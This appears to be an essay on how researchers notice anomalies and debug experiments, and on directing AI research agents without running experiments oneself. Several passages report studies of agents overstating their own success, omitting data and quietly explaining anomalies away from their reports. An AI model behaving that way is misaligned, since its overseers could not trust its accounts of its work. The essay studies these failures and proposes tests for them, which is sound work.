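
Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist then at McGill University, avoided relying on scientists' memories by recording them while they worked. He spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and taped their weekly meetings, at which one scientist presents recent results and the others question them. In a companion paper, *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories*, Dunbar (1997) reports that scientists interviewed only two days after a meeting or a discovery had forgotten key parts of their reasoning, and were surprised when they read the transcripts.

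In *How scientists think*, Dunbar bases his main analysis of surprises on four meetings of one laboratory, which he studied with his graduate student Lisa Baker. The scientists presented six experiments with a total of 70 conditions. Of the findings, 22 were expected, 18 were unexpected, and 30 came from exploratory work in which the scientists had made no prediction. Unexpected findings were thus 26% of the total, or 45% of those for which there was a prediction. Other sources give higher figures. Times Higher Education reports that more than half of the experiments discussed in Dunbar's recordings gave unexpected results, and a magazine profile quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* says that more than 75% of the data were unexpected in some laboratories.

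These numbers count different things in different sets of laboratories, so they don't necessarily conflict. None of them is a rate for science in general, and Dunbar and Baker chose their laboratory partly because it had produced many findings of both kinds. But if close to a quarter of results are surprising, a laboratory can't pursue every surprise and must regularly decide which ones to follow up.

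The biologists paid a lot of attention to surprises. Dunbar counted 176 group interactions about the 18 unexpected findings and 23 about the 22 expected ones, or roughly ten for each surprise and one for each expected result. Ten of the surprises were of a different kind from what the hypothesis predicted, and eight of those led someone to propose a new hypothesis. Volunteers in psychology experiments usually do much worse, and tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think.

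The scientists ignored surprises only early in a project, and only when the finding contradicted an *auxiliary hypothesis*, an assumption they had made to get the experiment to work, rather than a central assumption of the field. Late in a project, they followed up surprises of either sort. This policy seems reasonable because early experiments go wrong for many uninteresting reasons, but it can lead scientists to overlook a problem that matters. In the arithmetic test described earlier, the assumption that the model could finish its replies within the length limit was auxiliary, so someone who saw the unfinished replies in the first week would be inclined to ignore them.

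When the biologists did investigate an odd result, they tried explanations in roughly the same order. They first tried to classify it as something familiar, and from this they could often tell whether they had run the experiment correctly. If that failed, they looked for a chain of causes linking the result to a known concept, often by analogy with another organism. They proposed a new concept only when both attempts had failed.

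In one meeting, a postdoctoral researcher who worked on HIV presented five sets of findings and drew 11 conclusions from them. His colleagues improved the interpretation by narrowing, extending, replacing or rejecting seven of those conclusions. They worked from his presentation, so this is some of the best evidence that a person can judge an anomaly without having run the experiment that produced it.

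But the evidence covers only part of the process. Dunbar and Baker counted a finding as unexpected if the presenter had predicted something else or expressed surprise. This means the presenter had already noticed every anomaly they counted and brought it to the meeting, and the study didn't measure how many were missed or left out. The people who corrected the postdoc were also working scientists, with experiments and surprises of their own. Dunbar suggests, but did not test, that scientists learn strategies for dealing with unexpected findings by encountering many of them. A director of AI agents may be as good at questioning a presenter as any of these biologists, but her presenter is an agent, so she depends on what it noticed and chose to report.

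### The gorilla in the dataset

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, describe a small experiment on what people miss while analyzing data. They gave students an invented dataset that supposedly held the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, with men and women in separate files. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to say whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what they could conclude from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla.

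Students without a hypothesis found the gorilla more often, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (p = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe this as "almost five times more likely", but 4.8 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the probabilities is smaller. If 30% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 67% of the others did, a little over twice as many. The comparison included only 33 students, so even the odds ratio is very uncertain.

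The students could test all three hypotheses without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher found that students with hypotheses very often skipped the plot, so they never saw the gorilla in their files. The hypotheses seem to have hindered them more by changing what they looked at than by stopping them from recognising something in front of them. This matters more here than how many students missed the gorilla, because a director who receives three test results from an agent is in much the same position, however open-minded she is.

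Expectations can also affect people who do look at the plot. Yanai and Lercher (2021) later showed participants the same graph of invented data on wealth and happiness. The overall correlation was negative, but within each age group it was positive, so either reading was defensible. Among participants who expected a positive correlation, 42 of 119 (35%) concluded that there was one, compared with 7 of 52 (13%) among those who expected a negative one. Giving the director the raw plot would therefore help, but the director's expectations could still affect what they conclude from it.

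In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, a reply to the 2020 article, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis. They write that every look at a dataset involves some expectation about what might be there, and that every statistical tool has built-in assumptions about what is worth measuring. They compare exploration to fishing, where the choice of net depends on what the fisherman hopes to catch. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 because they knew from a theory what sort of instrument to build.

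They also doubt that finding a gorilla resembles making a discovery. The gorilla has nothing to do with health data, and a meteorologist who misses a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing of scientific interest. Everyone also knows what a gorilla looks like, whereas a scientist making a discovery has to recognise something new.

This last objection seems right, and it limits what the gorilla experiment can show. Bell Burnell's scruff looked like nothing in particular to someone who had not spent weeks with the charts. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that newcomers are best at noticing unexpected results. Yanai and Lercher themselves write that at the limits of knowledge a researcher needs a deep understanding of a field even to recognise a pattern as surprising, so they are closer to their critics than their article's title suggests.

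The point that all observation involves expectations is less damaging. Both groups of students had expectations of some kind, yet one group looked at more of the data. The difference was that the other group had a narrow assignment, and a director gives an agent a narrow assignment whenever she asks it to test one hypothesis and report back.

Felin and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked expert radiologists to search the scans for nodules. The gorilla was 48 times the size of a nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. They had the raw images and years of training in how to read them, but the task directed their attention elsewhere. Felin and colleagues say the radiologists would presumably have found the gorilla if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual. That is a plausible guess, and a director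 can easily add the same request to an agent's instructions, but whether it helps depends on what the agent counts as unusual.

### Where anomalies get lost in AI experiments

Some anomalies in AI research never occur because the experiment is too short or the test too narrow. In *grokking*, a neural network memorises its training examples, seems to stop learning anything useful for a long time, and then begins to answer new examples correctly. Stopping training when the score on new examples has been flat for a while saves computing time and is usually sensible, but a researcher who tells an agent to follow this rule will not see grokking happen.

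Emergent misalignment is similarly hard to notice. A team that trains a model on insecure code and tests it only on code can't discover that the model's answers on other topics have changed. Even a broader test may not be enough, as Dubiński and colleagues found with their code template. Someone has to think to ask an off-topic question, or to ask it in an odd format, before anyone can notice the anomaly.

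Observations ought to be easier to record in AI research than in most sciences. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 people who do hands-on scientific work, including physicists who make tiny fuel capsules for nuclear fusion. Some capsules feel right or wrong when a physicist handles them with precision tools. Neither written notes nor video captures that feeling, so others learn of it only if the physicist mentions it. A language model's output, by contrast, is text, which an agent can easily save in full. Information is usually lost later, when a script turns thousands of saved answers into one percentage.

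In Nadaf's experiment, for example, the misalignment rate fell when the model's language collapsed. Anyone who read any ten of the answers would have seen that something had gone wrong, but the rate alone looked like an improvement, and people are less likely to investigate good results. A summary can therefore hide an anomaly and leave the reader more confident than before.

### Do AI agents notice and report anomalies?

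A director who never opens the data loses much less if agents notice anomalies and report them. One case is a scientist's experience with Kosmos, an autonomous research system. According to *Kosmos* (2025), the paper that introduced it, a scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. The system then coordinates agents that analyse the data and search the literature, and it presents each discovery in a scientific report.

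*AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily about how AI is changing research, describes a molecular geneticist at Stanford who gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished between two kinds of DNA region. After the scientist corrected it, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

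The story can support either side. Kosmos had the whole dataset but left out a column that the geneticist knew to be important, and on its own it would presumably have delivered a report without the finding. But she corrected the omission, and Kosmos did the analysis. She could not have solved the problem by reading the raw data as Bell Burnell read her charts, because 30 million rows at one row per second would take almost a year without sleep. She needed to know what the column meant and to find out that Kosmos had not used it. The newspaper article doesn't explain how she found out, which is what a director would most want to know. It also describes a single case, with no count of how often Kosmos overlooks things or how often scientists catch it.

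The usual way of checking such a system would not count what it missed. For the Kosmos paper, expert scientists rated the accuracy of 102 statements from three of the system's reports. This is a sensible test of whether the statements are true, but a report can be accurate in every sentence and still ignore an important column of the data. To measure omissions, the experts would need to know beforehand what was in the data.

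An agent may also notice an anomaly and then explain it away. In the immigration study by Miao and colleagues, one agent did this with a relationship that another reported as a finding. Dunbar's biologists also began by trying to fit odd results into what they already knew, and such explanations are quite often correct. But the biologists then had to defend their explanation to a room of colleagues. An agent that works alone can settle on an explanation before it writes the report, and the director may never learn that the result was in question.

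Some researchers are trying to build alerts into experiments. Zhang describes LabOS, a system developed by Le Cong of Stanford, Mengdi Wang of Princeton and their colleagues, which combines AI agents with smart glasses. It monitors a scientist's work at the bench and raises an alarm when the experiment departs from the expected course. This could be very useful for catching a skipped step or a wrong quantity, where the expected course is clear in advance. Bell Burnell's scruff would be harder to catch, because the telescope was working as designed and she had followed procedure. An alarm would have needed a good model of ordinary charts, including all the usual kinds of interference, and some way to tell a new kind of signal from a rare but known one.

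A laboratory could test how well its agents notice anomalies by planting some in their data, such as a block of duplicated answers or a column that reverses the main result, and then reading the run logs as well as the reports. The logs would help distinguish failures that look identical to a director who reads only the reports. If the agent never displayed the duplicated answers, it had no chance to notice them, and different instructions might be enough to fix this. If it displayed them and went on without comment, it probably lacked the expectation it needed to notice them. If it remarked on them in its working notes, decided they were harmless, and left them out of the report, it did notice them, but it also made a judgment about their importance that the director thought she was making herself.

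## What does debugging reveal that a finished result does not?

An unexpected result may be a discovery or the result of a mistake in the code. Researchers usually find out by debugging, which means looking for a fault, fixing it and seeing whether the result changes. Most software makes this easier by crashing or printing an error message, but machine-learning code often runs to the end and returns a plausible number while doing the wrong thing, which engineers call *silent failure*.

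One reason is that a network can learn to compensate for a mistake in the code. Andrej Karpathy (2019) gives two examples in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. Suppose a researcher trains a network to tell whether the car in a photograph faces left or right. She adds mirror images to the training data but forgets to swap their labels. The network can learn to recognise mirrored photographs, perhaps from the backwards lettering, and reverse its answer for those. It then works fairly well, but not as well as it should. Her code might also mix data from different photographs in a *batch*, the group that the network processes together. Karpathy says the network will typically still train acceptably because it learns to ignore the other examples. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found a fault of this kind in timm, a major library of image models. One model's prediction for a photograph depended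 on which other photographs were in the batch.

Bugs are also hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If a new method scores 71%, the researcher can't tell from the score that correct code would have given 74%. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent bugs have no universal test of correctness, because what counts as correct depends on the operation and the data. The *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, is not much help either, because a program with a silent bug may produce a loss curve similar to that of a correct program, according to *TTrace* (2025).

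Silent faults are common even in code that many people use. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check language-model training. The system found 61 problems across five models and three software frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. The paper also cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2023) of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep-learning frameworks, 24.3% of which gave wrong results without a crash. Both figures cover only bugs that somebody found, so the true share of silent ones is probably higher.

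### Two accounts of looking for faults

Karpathy starts a project by reading the data, often for hours, before he writes any network code. He once found duplicate examples this way, and another time found corrupted images and labels. Then he builds a very simple model and works out what each number should be before he looks at it. A network that has learned nothing and must choose among ten classes should start with a loss of −log(1/10), or about 2.3. If he trains it on a few examples, it should memorise them perfectly. If he replaces every input with zeros, it should do worse, and if it doesn't, the model wasn't using the data. He doesn't have a right answer to compare the full result with, so he tests small cases where he does.

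He also inspects the data immediately before it enters the network, since the code that prepares it may have changed it. He calls this the only "source of truth" and says this check has saved him more times than he can count.

Matthew Rahtz (2018) describes a longer debugging effort in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. As a side project, he tried to reproduce a method from OpenAI and DeepMind for training an agent with human feedback. People compare short video clips of the agent's behaviour, a network called the reward predictor learns which behaviour they prefer, and the agent trains to earn a high predicted reward. Rahtz's first version ran and the reward predictor's accuracy looked fine, but the agent didn't learn, and it took him a couple of months to find out why.

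An unexplained improvement led Rahtz to a bug in his code. His network did much better when he gave it the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves. He was tempted to keep the change and move on, but he couldn't see why it should matter so much in such a simple environment. Subtracting one frame from the next turns an unchanging background into zeros, which made him suspect that his pixel values were on the wrong scale. He had forgotten to *normalise* the inputs (put them on a standard scale) in one of his two training loops.

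If he had stopped at the improvement, he could have truthfully reported that frame differences help. A director who read that might have spent the next month on better ways to represent motion.

Rahtz found other faults that a finished result would not have shown. While tidying up, he noticed that he had implemented *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, incorrectly. When he corrected it, training stopped working, although the reward predictor was as accurate as before. Later he reran three copies of a job that had once succeeded, and only one succeeded again. By then he knew that a single failed run was very weak evidence about the method. He had expected the project to take three months, but it took about eight. Getting the code to work in one supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it.

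### What a null result is worth

If a director had asked Rahtz during those two months whether the method worked, he would have had to say it didn't seem to. How much the director should then have lowered her opinion of the method depends on how likely it was that his code was broken.

Let *p* be the probability, before the experiment, that the idea works. Let *b* be the probability that the execution is broken in a way that returns a null result whether or not the idea works. If the execution is sound, the experiment detects a working idea 80% of the time (its *power*), and wrongly reports an effect for a useless idea 5% of the time (its *false-positive rate*). Then

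P(null | works) = b + (1 − b) × 0.20

P(null | doesn't work) = b + (1 − b) × 0.95

and, by Bayes' rule,

P(works | null) = p × P(null | works) / [p × P(null | works) + (1 − p) × P(null | doesn't work)].

With p = 0.5 and no chance of broken execution, this gives 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or 17%. With a 40% chance of broken execution (b = 0.4), the two probabilities of a null result become 0.52 and 0.97, which gives 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.97), or 35%.

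| Chance that execution is broken (b) | Chance that the idea works, after a null |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 44% |
| 1 | 50% |

In the bottom row, she has learned nothing from the experiment. The values of b are illustrative, but the difference between 17% and 35% could easily change a decision. If another attempt is worthwhile whenever the idea has at least a 25% chance of working, she should drop the idea in the first case and try again in the third.

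Repeating an experiment only partly makes up for the risk of faulty code, and it helps even less when the repeats share code. After three null results from sound code, the chance that the idea works is below 1%. If b is 0.4 and each experiment has its own code, with independent faults, the chance is 13%. If all three share code that is broken for all of them or for none, the chance is still 31%. The director whose three tests of written-out reasoning shared one length limit was in this position. AI agents can produce many experiments from one shared codebase, and someone who counts the null results will feel more certain than she should.

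Positive results are more reliable in this calculation, but only under the assumption that broken code never produces one. A positive result then means a 94% chance that the idea works, whatever b is. In practice, some faults do produce false successes. Karpathy mentions an *off-by-one* error, a slip of one position in a sequence, that gives a model what it is supposed to predict. If there were a 10% chance of a fault that always returns a positive result, and no other faults, the chance that the idea works would fall from 94% to 85%.

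Someone who has debugged the code has evidence about b. She knows which checks the code passed, what bugs she found, and whether those bugs would have hidden an effect. This evidence may raise b as well as lower it, since a researcher who fixed five bugs yesterday has reason to suspect a sixth. When Rahtz found the missing normalisation, he could disregard two months of failures. Someone who had only a list of those failed runs would have counted them against the method.

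### A better algorithm, or better code

Details of the code can mislead researchers even when nothing is broken. The best-known demonstration is *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and its successor PPO, on simulated robots. Both algorithms try to limit how much the robot's behaviour changes in one training step. TRPO does this with an explicit constraint, and PPO with clipping, a simpler method that removes the incentive for large changes. Researchers had widely credited clipping for PPO's better results.

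When Engstrom and colleagues went through the standard PPO code, they found nine further details that the PPO paper had barely described or left out. The code rescaled rewards and observations, for instance, and chose the network's starting weights in a particular way. The researchers then tested each algorithm with and without such details, training at least 80 agents for each figure. These are the average rewards on three tasks:

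| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

PPO clearly outscores TRPO on every task when the first row is compared with the last. When TRPO has the details too, PPO's lead falls from 501 points to 242 on Walker2d and from 470 to 47 on Hopper, and TRPO wins by 224 on Humanoid. A tuned version of PPO without clipping scored about the same as ordinary PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, but worse on Walker2d.

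A director who saw plain TRPO score 586 on Humanoid, against PPO's 806, would probably have dropped TRPO. The TRPO code had no bug, but dropping it would have been the same mistake as trusting a null result from broken code. A director who tried to build on PPO's success by improving its clipping would have been working on the wrong part.

She could have avoided both mistakes without writing code by asking for an *ablation*, an experiment that removes components to see which ones matter. An agent can run one, but someone first has to know that the details exist, and Engstrom and colleagues learned of them by reading the code. Computing costs limited their full ablation to four of the nine details, so they can't say exactly how much each one contributes. They also thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first implementation.

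### Faults that teach little about the question

Researchers need not do all their own debugging, because much of it has nothing to do with their ideas. Rahtz lost several hours to incompatible versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics processors. Wen and colleagues cite a study of a Microsoft platform in which 35% of 400 sampled program failures came from differences between the developer's computer and the platform. On another company's platform, training failures serious enough to escalate took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose. A researcher who hands a failure like that to an agent loses little and saves most of a working week. In two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could debug and manage processors without help, even though they lacked research judgment.

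Robotic laboratories already separate people from much of the physical work. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and measure new materials overnight. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. So people can diagnose at least some faults remotely, provided that the fault stops the machine and is visible on camera.

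The A-Lab's best-known error was in a 2023 *Nature* paper, in which its researchers reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials by itself. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. No alarm could have alerted a student to these problems. The critics had not run the robots and, like the HIV researcher's colleagues in Dunbar's study, did not need to in order to spot them.

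Learning about a fault informs research judgment if it should change what a researcher believes about the idea, how far she trusts earlier results, or what she tries next. Finding the missing normalisation changed all three for Rahtz. Discovering that the wrong CUDA version is stopping a program from starting changes none of them, because a program that never ran produced no result to misinterpret.

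An uninformative fault can still do harm if someone records it as evidence against the idea behind the experiment. *MLReplicate* (2026) describes an automated research pipeline in which one component wrote a model that expected text, images and audio, while another supplied only text. Such a mismatch can use up the pipeline's allowed repair attempts, and the pipeline then marks the experiment as failed. The idea has not been tested, but a director who sees only "failed" might mistake this for a null result.

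It is also hard to tell which bugs matter before diagnosing them. Rahtz noticed that his program processed slightly fewer frames per second over time. It looked like a dull efficiency problem, so he ignored it, and for several months he missed a bug in how parts of the program ran at the same time. Wen and colleagues warn that a library older than the framework expects may also change results without causing an error. A director who tells her agents to deal with the boring bugs and report the interesting ones is relying on them to tell the two apart.

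Even the informative faults may not teach every kind of judgment. Rahtz felt afterwards that his engineering had improved a lot and that he could recognise common implementation mistakes, but that his research ability had not improved much. He thought the harder part of research was finding ideas that were both interesting and feasible, and that he might have learned more about that by reading influential papers and writing critical summaries of them. This is one person's impression of one project, but it suggests that debugging mainly improves a researcher's estimate of b and does less to improve p, her sense of which ideas are likely to work.

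### Could an agent report the chance that its code is broken?

If the director lacks the evidence seen while debugging, the agent that did the debugging could give it to her. It could report the checks it ran, the faults it found, and whether the same code detects a known effect. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents, already separates unsound implementation, such as missing normalisation, from errors in planning and analysis. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) instructs agents to change one variable per experiment and to run quick sanity checks before full benchmarks.

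Amazon's system goes furthest in this direction. Before loading a model, it fills every parameter with an invalid value, which exposes any parameter the loading code skips. It also trains for one step with the learning rate at zero, and the exported model should then be identical to the original. For some checks, it plants a fault in a copy of the data and accepts the check only if it catches the fault. An agent runs the checks under fixed rules, a second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person approves the plan and confirms the problems. The system's use in research is limited because every check needs a trusted reference. A new idea has references for its parts, such as the model it starts from, but none for the final result.

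How much a passed check should reassure the director depends on which faults it can catch. Gwardys's tool runs 18 quick checks on a model before training. On unseen models, it caught 78% of the bugs that Gwardys had planted. But of 28 real bugs that programmers had asked about on Stack Overflow, such a tool could detect only three. Suppose b is 0.4 and the code passes. If the tool catches 78% of faults and never raises a false alarm, b falls to 0.13, and a null result leaves a 24% chance that the idea works. If it catches three in 28, b is still 0.37 and the chance is 34%, almost what it was without the check. A director who reads only "All sanity checks passed" can't tell which case applies.

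Agents sometimes report faults without being asked. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a study of a self-improving research agent, agents told the operator that a testing program he had supplied crashed because it had blanks in it, that two benchmark files were identical, and that one of his mathematical routines returned invalid values at a particular point.

Agents' overall verdicts on their own work are less reliable. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four agents each tried to reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. They claimed 128 successes, but another language model that independently checked the logs and outputs found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overstated its success, claiming 43 reproductions when the check found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash understated its own, claiming 19 when the check found 27. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main failure was that the agent rebuilt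 a method without comparing any part of it with the paper's own numbers. In successful attempts that required rebuilding something, the agent usually made this comparison before running the full experiment.

The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents may judge their own work better than the ones it tested. A laboratory can find out by planting faults in some of its well-checked experiments and asking its agents each time how likely the code is to be broken. If the code is broken in about 40% of the cases where an agent answers 0.4, the director can use that number directly in the calculation.

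## Can people direct experiments well if they do not run them?

Senior scientists have long directed experiments that students and technicians run. Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013), in *Adaptating Organization in Science*, cite the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's finding that researchers in molecular biology and high-energy physics often stop bench work once they lead a laboratory. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, surveyed the more than 300 leading scientists it funds and found that most no longer had time to do experiments themselves, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*.

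The institute chose these scientists because it thought their research was excellent, so their record is good evidence that people can keep directing experiments well after they stop running them. But nearly all of them had run experiments for years before they stopped, so their record provides little evidence about whether someone who had never run any could learn to direct them. Universities seldom give a laboratory to anyone without that experience, so the rarity of such directors doesn't show that they would fail.

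Some evidence comes from comparing directors who still do hands-on work with directors who have stopped. There is little evidence about people who never did such work, beyond the case of a sociologist who spent decades among physicists.

### A sociologist among physicists

In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins, of Cardiff University, began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space produced by events such as the collision of two black holes. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all of their conferences and workshops, and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus, but he could discuss the physics over lunch and thought he understood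 it well enough to make reasonable technical judgments.

Collins calls this *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk and reason competently about a field's work without being able to do it. He calls the ability to do the work *contributory expertise*. He points out that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in a position similar to his.

Collins, a sociologist, tested himself with an *imitation game*, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers and tried to identify the sociologist's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

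This is a good result for Collins. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of identifying him, the chance that all nine would fail is only about 4%. But all nine read the same seven pairs of answers, so the result could be partly due to the choice of questions or to the one physicist he was compared with.

In 2015, when he had been less involved with the field for about ten years, Collins took a longer test. It had eight new questions, and this time other people answered them too. Markers gave each answer from 1 point ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it), without being told who had written it, so the maximum was 32. The average scores were:

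| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by social scientists new to the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |

Collins scored almost as well as the specialists, and much better than physicists who shared a department with some of the specialists. How he marked other people's answers is more relevant here, because a director spends more time judging answers than giving them. His marks distinguished the specialists from the astronomers at least as clearly as the specialists' own marks did, while the newcomers gave everyone about the same mark. Two physicists from another university also marked the answers, and one of them did little better than chance.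 General scientific training was therefore a poor substitute for years of conversation with people in the field.

Some of the questions resembled decisions a director has to make. One was how a detector's sensitivity would change if its laser were ten times more powerful. Another was what to conclude if the detectors ran for five years, through a supernova in our galaxy and 200 gamma-ray bursts, and found nothing. But the person who wrote the questions had already picked out the relevant facts. Nobody gave Collins a noisy recording and asked whether anything was wrong with it. Nor did anyone have him choose the next experiment and then run it to see whether he had chosen well. Passing the test shows that he understood the field and could recognise a good answer, but not whether he would have thought of the questions himself.

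A laboratory could test this more directly in AI research, where many experiments are cheap. It could show the same half-finished projects to practising researchers and to people who have only talked with such researchers, ask each person for the next step, and run every step they propose.

### How the expertise faded

Collins says that interactional expertise degrades without constant contact with the field, and one of his own answers on the second test was out of date. The question asked why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought he was right and the physicists were wrong, but after many inquiries he learned that his answer had been correct ten years earlier. At that time, physicists worried mainly about the changing gravitational pull of moving air, which a shallow tunnel would reduce. They had since decided that the more serious problem was the pull of tiny ripples in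 the ground, and avoiding that would mean digging much deeper.

He could have corrected this with a short conversation. He found it much harder to make up for no longer knowing the people. When the detectors picked up a promising signal in September 2015, he saved 104 of the emails that physicists sent one another in the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he knew roughly 20, and he often couldn't tell how seriously to take what the others wrote.

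Collins illustrates the importance of this knowledge with a 1996 paper by the physicist Joseph Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused years of controversy. Weber reported that those detections coincided with gamma-ray bursts. When Collins asked physicists what they thought of the paper, he found that none of them had read it, because they no longer trusted Weber enough. Nearly twenty years later, the paper still passed the automatic screening of a large physics preprint server because it looked respectable.

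Collins and Robert Evans, his colleague at Cardiff, therefore rank interactional expertise above *primary source knowledge*, which comes from reading a field's papers. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) summarises their view that someone with only primary source knowledge may not know what matters to the field.

A director of AI agents needs similar knowledge about her agents. In the reproduction study described earlier, one model overstated its successes and another understated them. Someone who works with one model every day may learn how far to trust it, but she will have to learn this again when the laboratory replaces the model, which can happen several times a year.

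Collins's case suggests that maintaining judgment requires contact with the people who do the work, but not necessarily doing the work oneself. He had never worked at the bench, so leaving it can't explain his decline. But for the last few years he had gone to fewer meetings, only about one a year.

### Does understanding a practice require taking part in it?

Many philosophers would have expected Collins to fail his first test. Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, argued from 1967 onwards that a computer could not have human-like intelligence without a body that let it move around and experience the world. On this view, people understand a practice by taking part in it.

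Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth but had become entirely fluent through conversation. The philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, which could have given her a basis for learning about space and movement. Collins answered that if so little of a body is enough, people can learn nearly everything practical through talk.

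In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) argued that Collins misunderstood embodiment and treated activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as if they all had the same kind of knowledge. In a later exchange with Dreyfus and Collins, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger accepted that Collins's evidence about learning through language was valuable, though he still had objections.

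Collins's experiments with blind people are evidence for his view. In imitation games, blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins's explanation is that blind people spend their lives among sighted people who talk about what they see, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

The objection about journalists and administrators is more serious for this subject than the dispute about bodies. A journalist needs to follow what physicists say, and an administrator may have to stop one of their projects. Both may be able to pass an imitation game, but nobody has shown that passing one prepares them equally well for their jobs. The dispute about bodies matters less because a researcher who directs AI agents has a body and has used computers all her life. She may lack practice in one kind of work, and Madeleine's case doesn't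 show how much difference that makes.

Collins's own theory limits how far a laboratory could separate directing experiments from running them. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins argues that a group's language depends on its members' bodies and activities, but that an individual can learn the language without sharing them. In his example, a person who has never held a racket can learn what playing tennis is like by talking to players, but there would be no tennis talk to learn from if nobody played.

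In the same way, one member of a research team could probably do without hands-on experience if her colleagues had plenty of it. But if all of them directed agents and nobody had run an experiment for ten years, they could only learn from one another's memories of old experiments. They could also talk to the agents, which run the current experiments, but it is unknown whether that would work as well as talking to people who run experiments.

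### The laser that nobody could build from an article

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the classic argument that people know more than they can tell. For example, a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, and a formula gives how sharply to turn for a given lean and speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off. Polanyi thought that scientists rely on the same kind of tacit knowledge when they handle instruments or recognise a specimen.

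In an early study, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) looked at how laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. The laser uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, and the difficulty is passing electricity evenly through the gas without making a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He reports that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even after a visit, they often failed at first and had to go back.

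Secrecy was part of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that its authors have done something, but never gives enough detail for others to do it. Another scientist said he told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. Failures to reproduce the work from those early articles are therefore weak evidence that the missing knowledge could not have been written down.

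Collins's better evidence is that the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found this impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. In another case, an experienced builder looked at someone else's laser and saw that it worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience.

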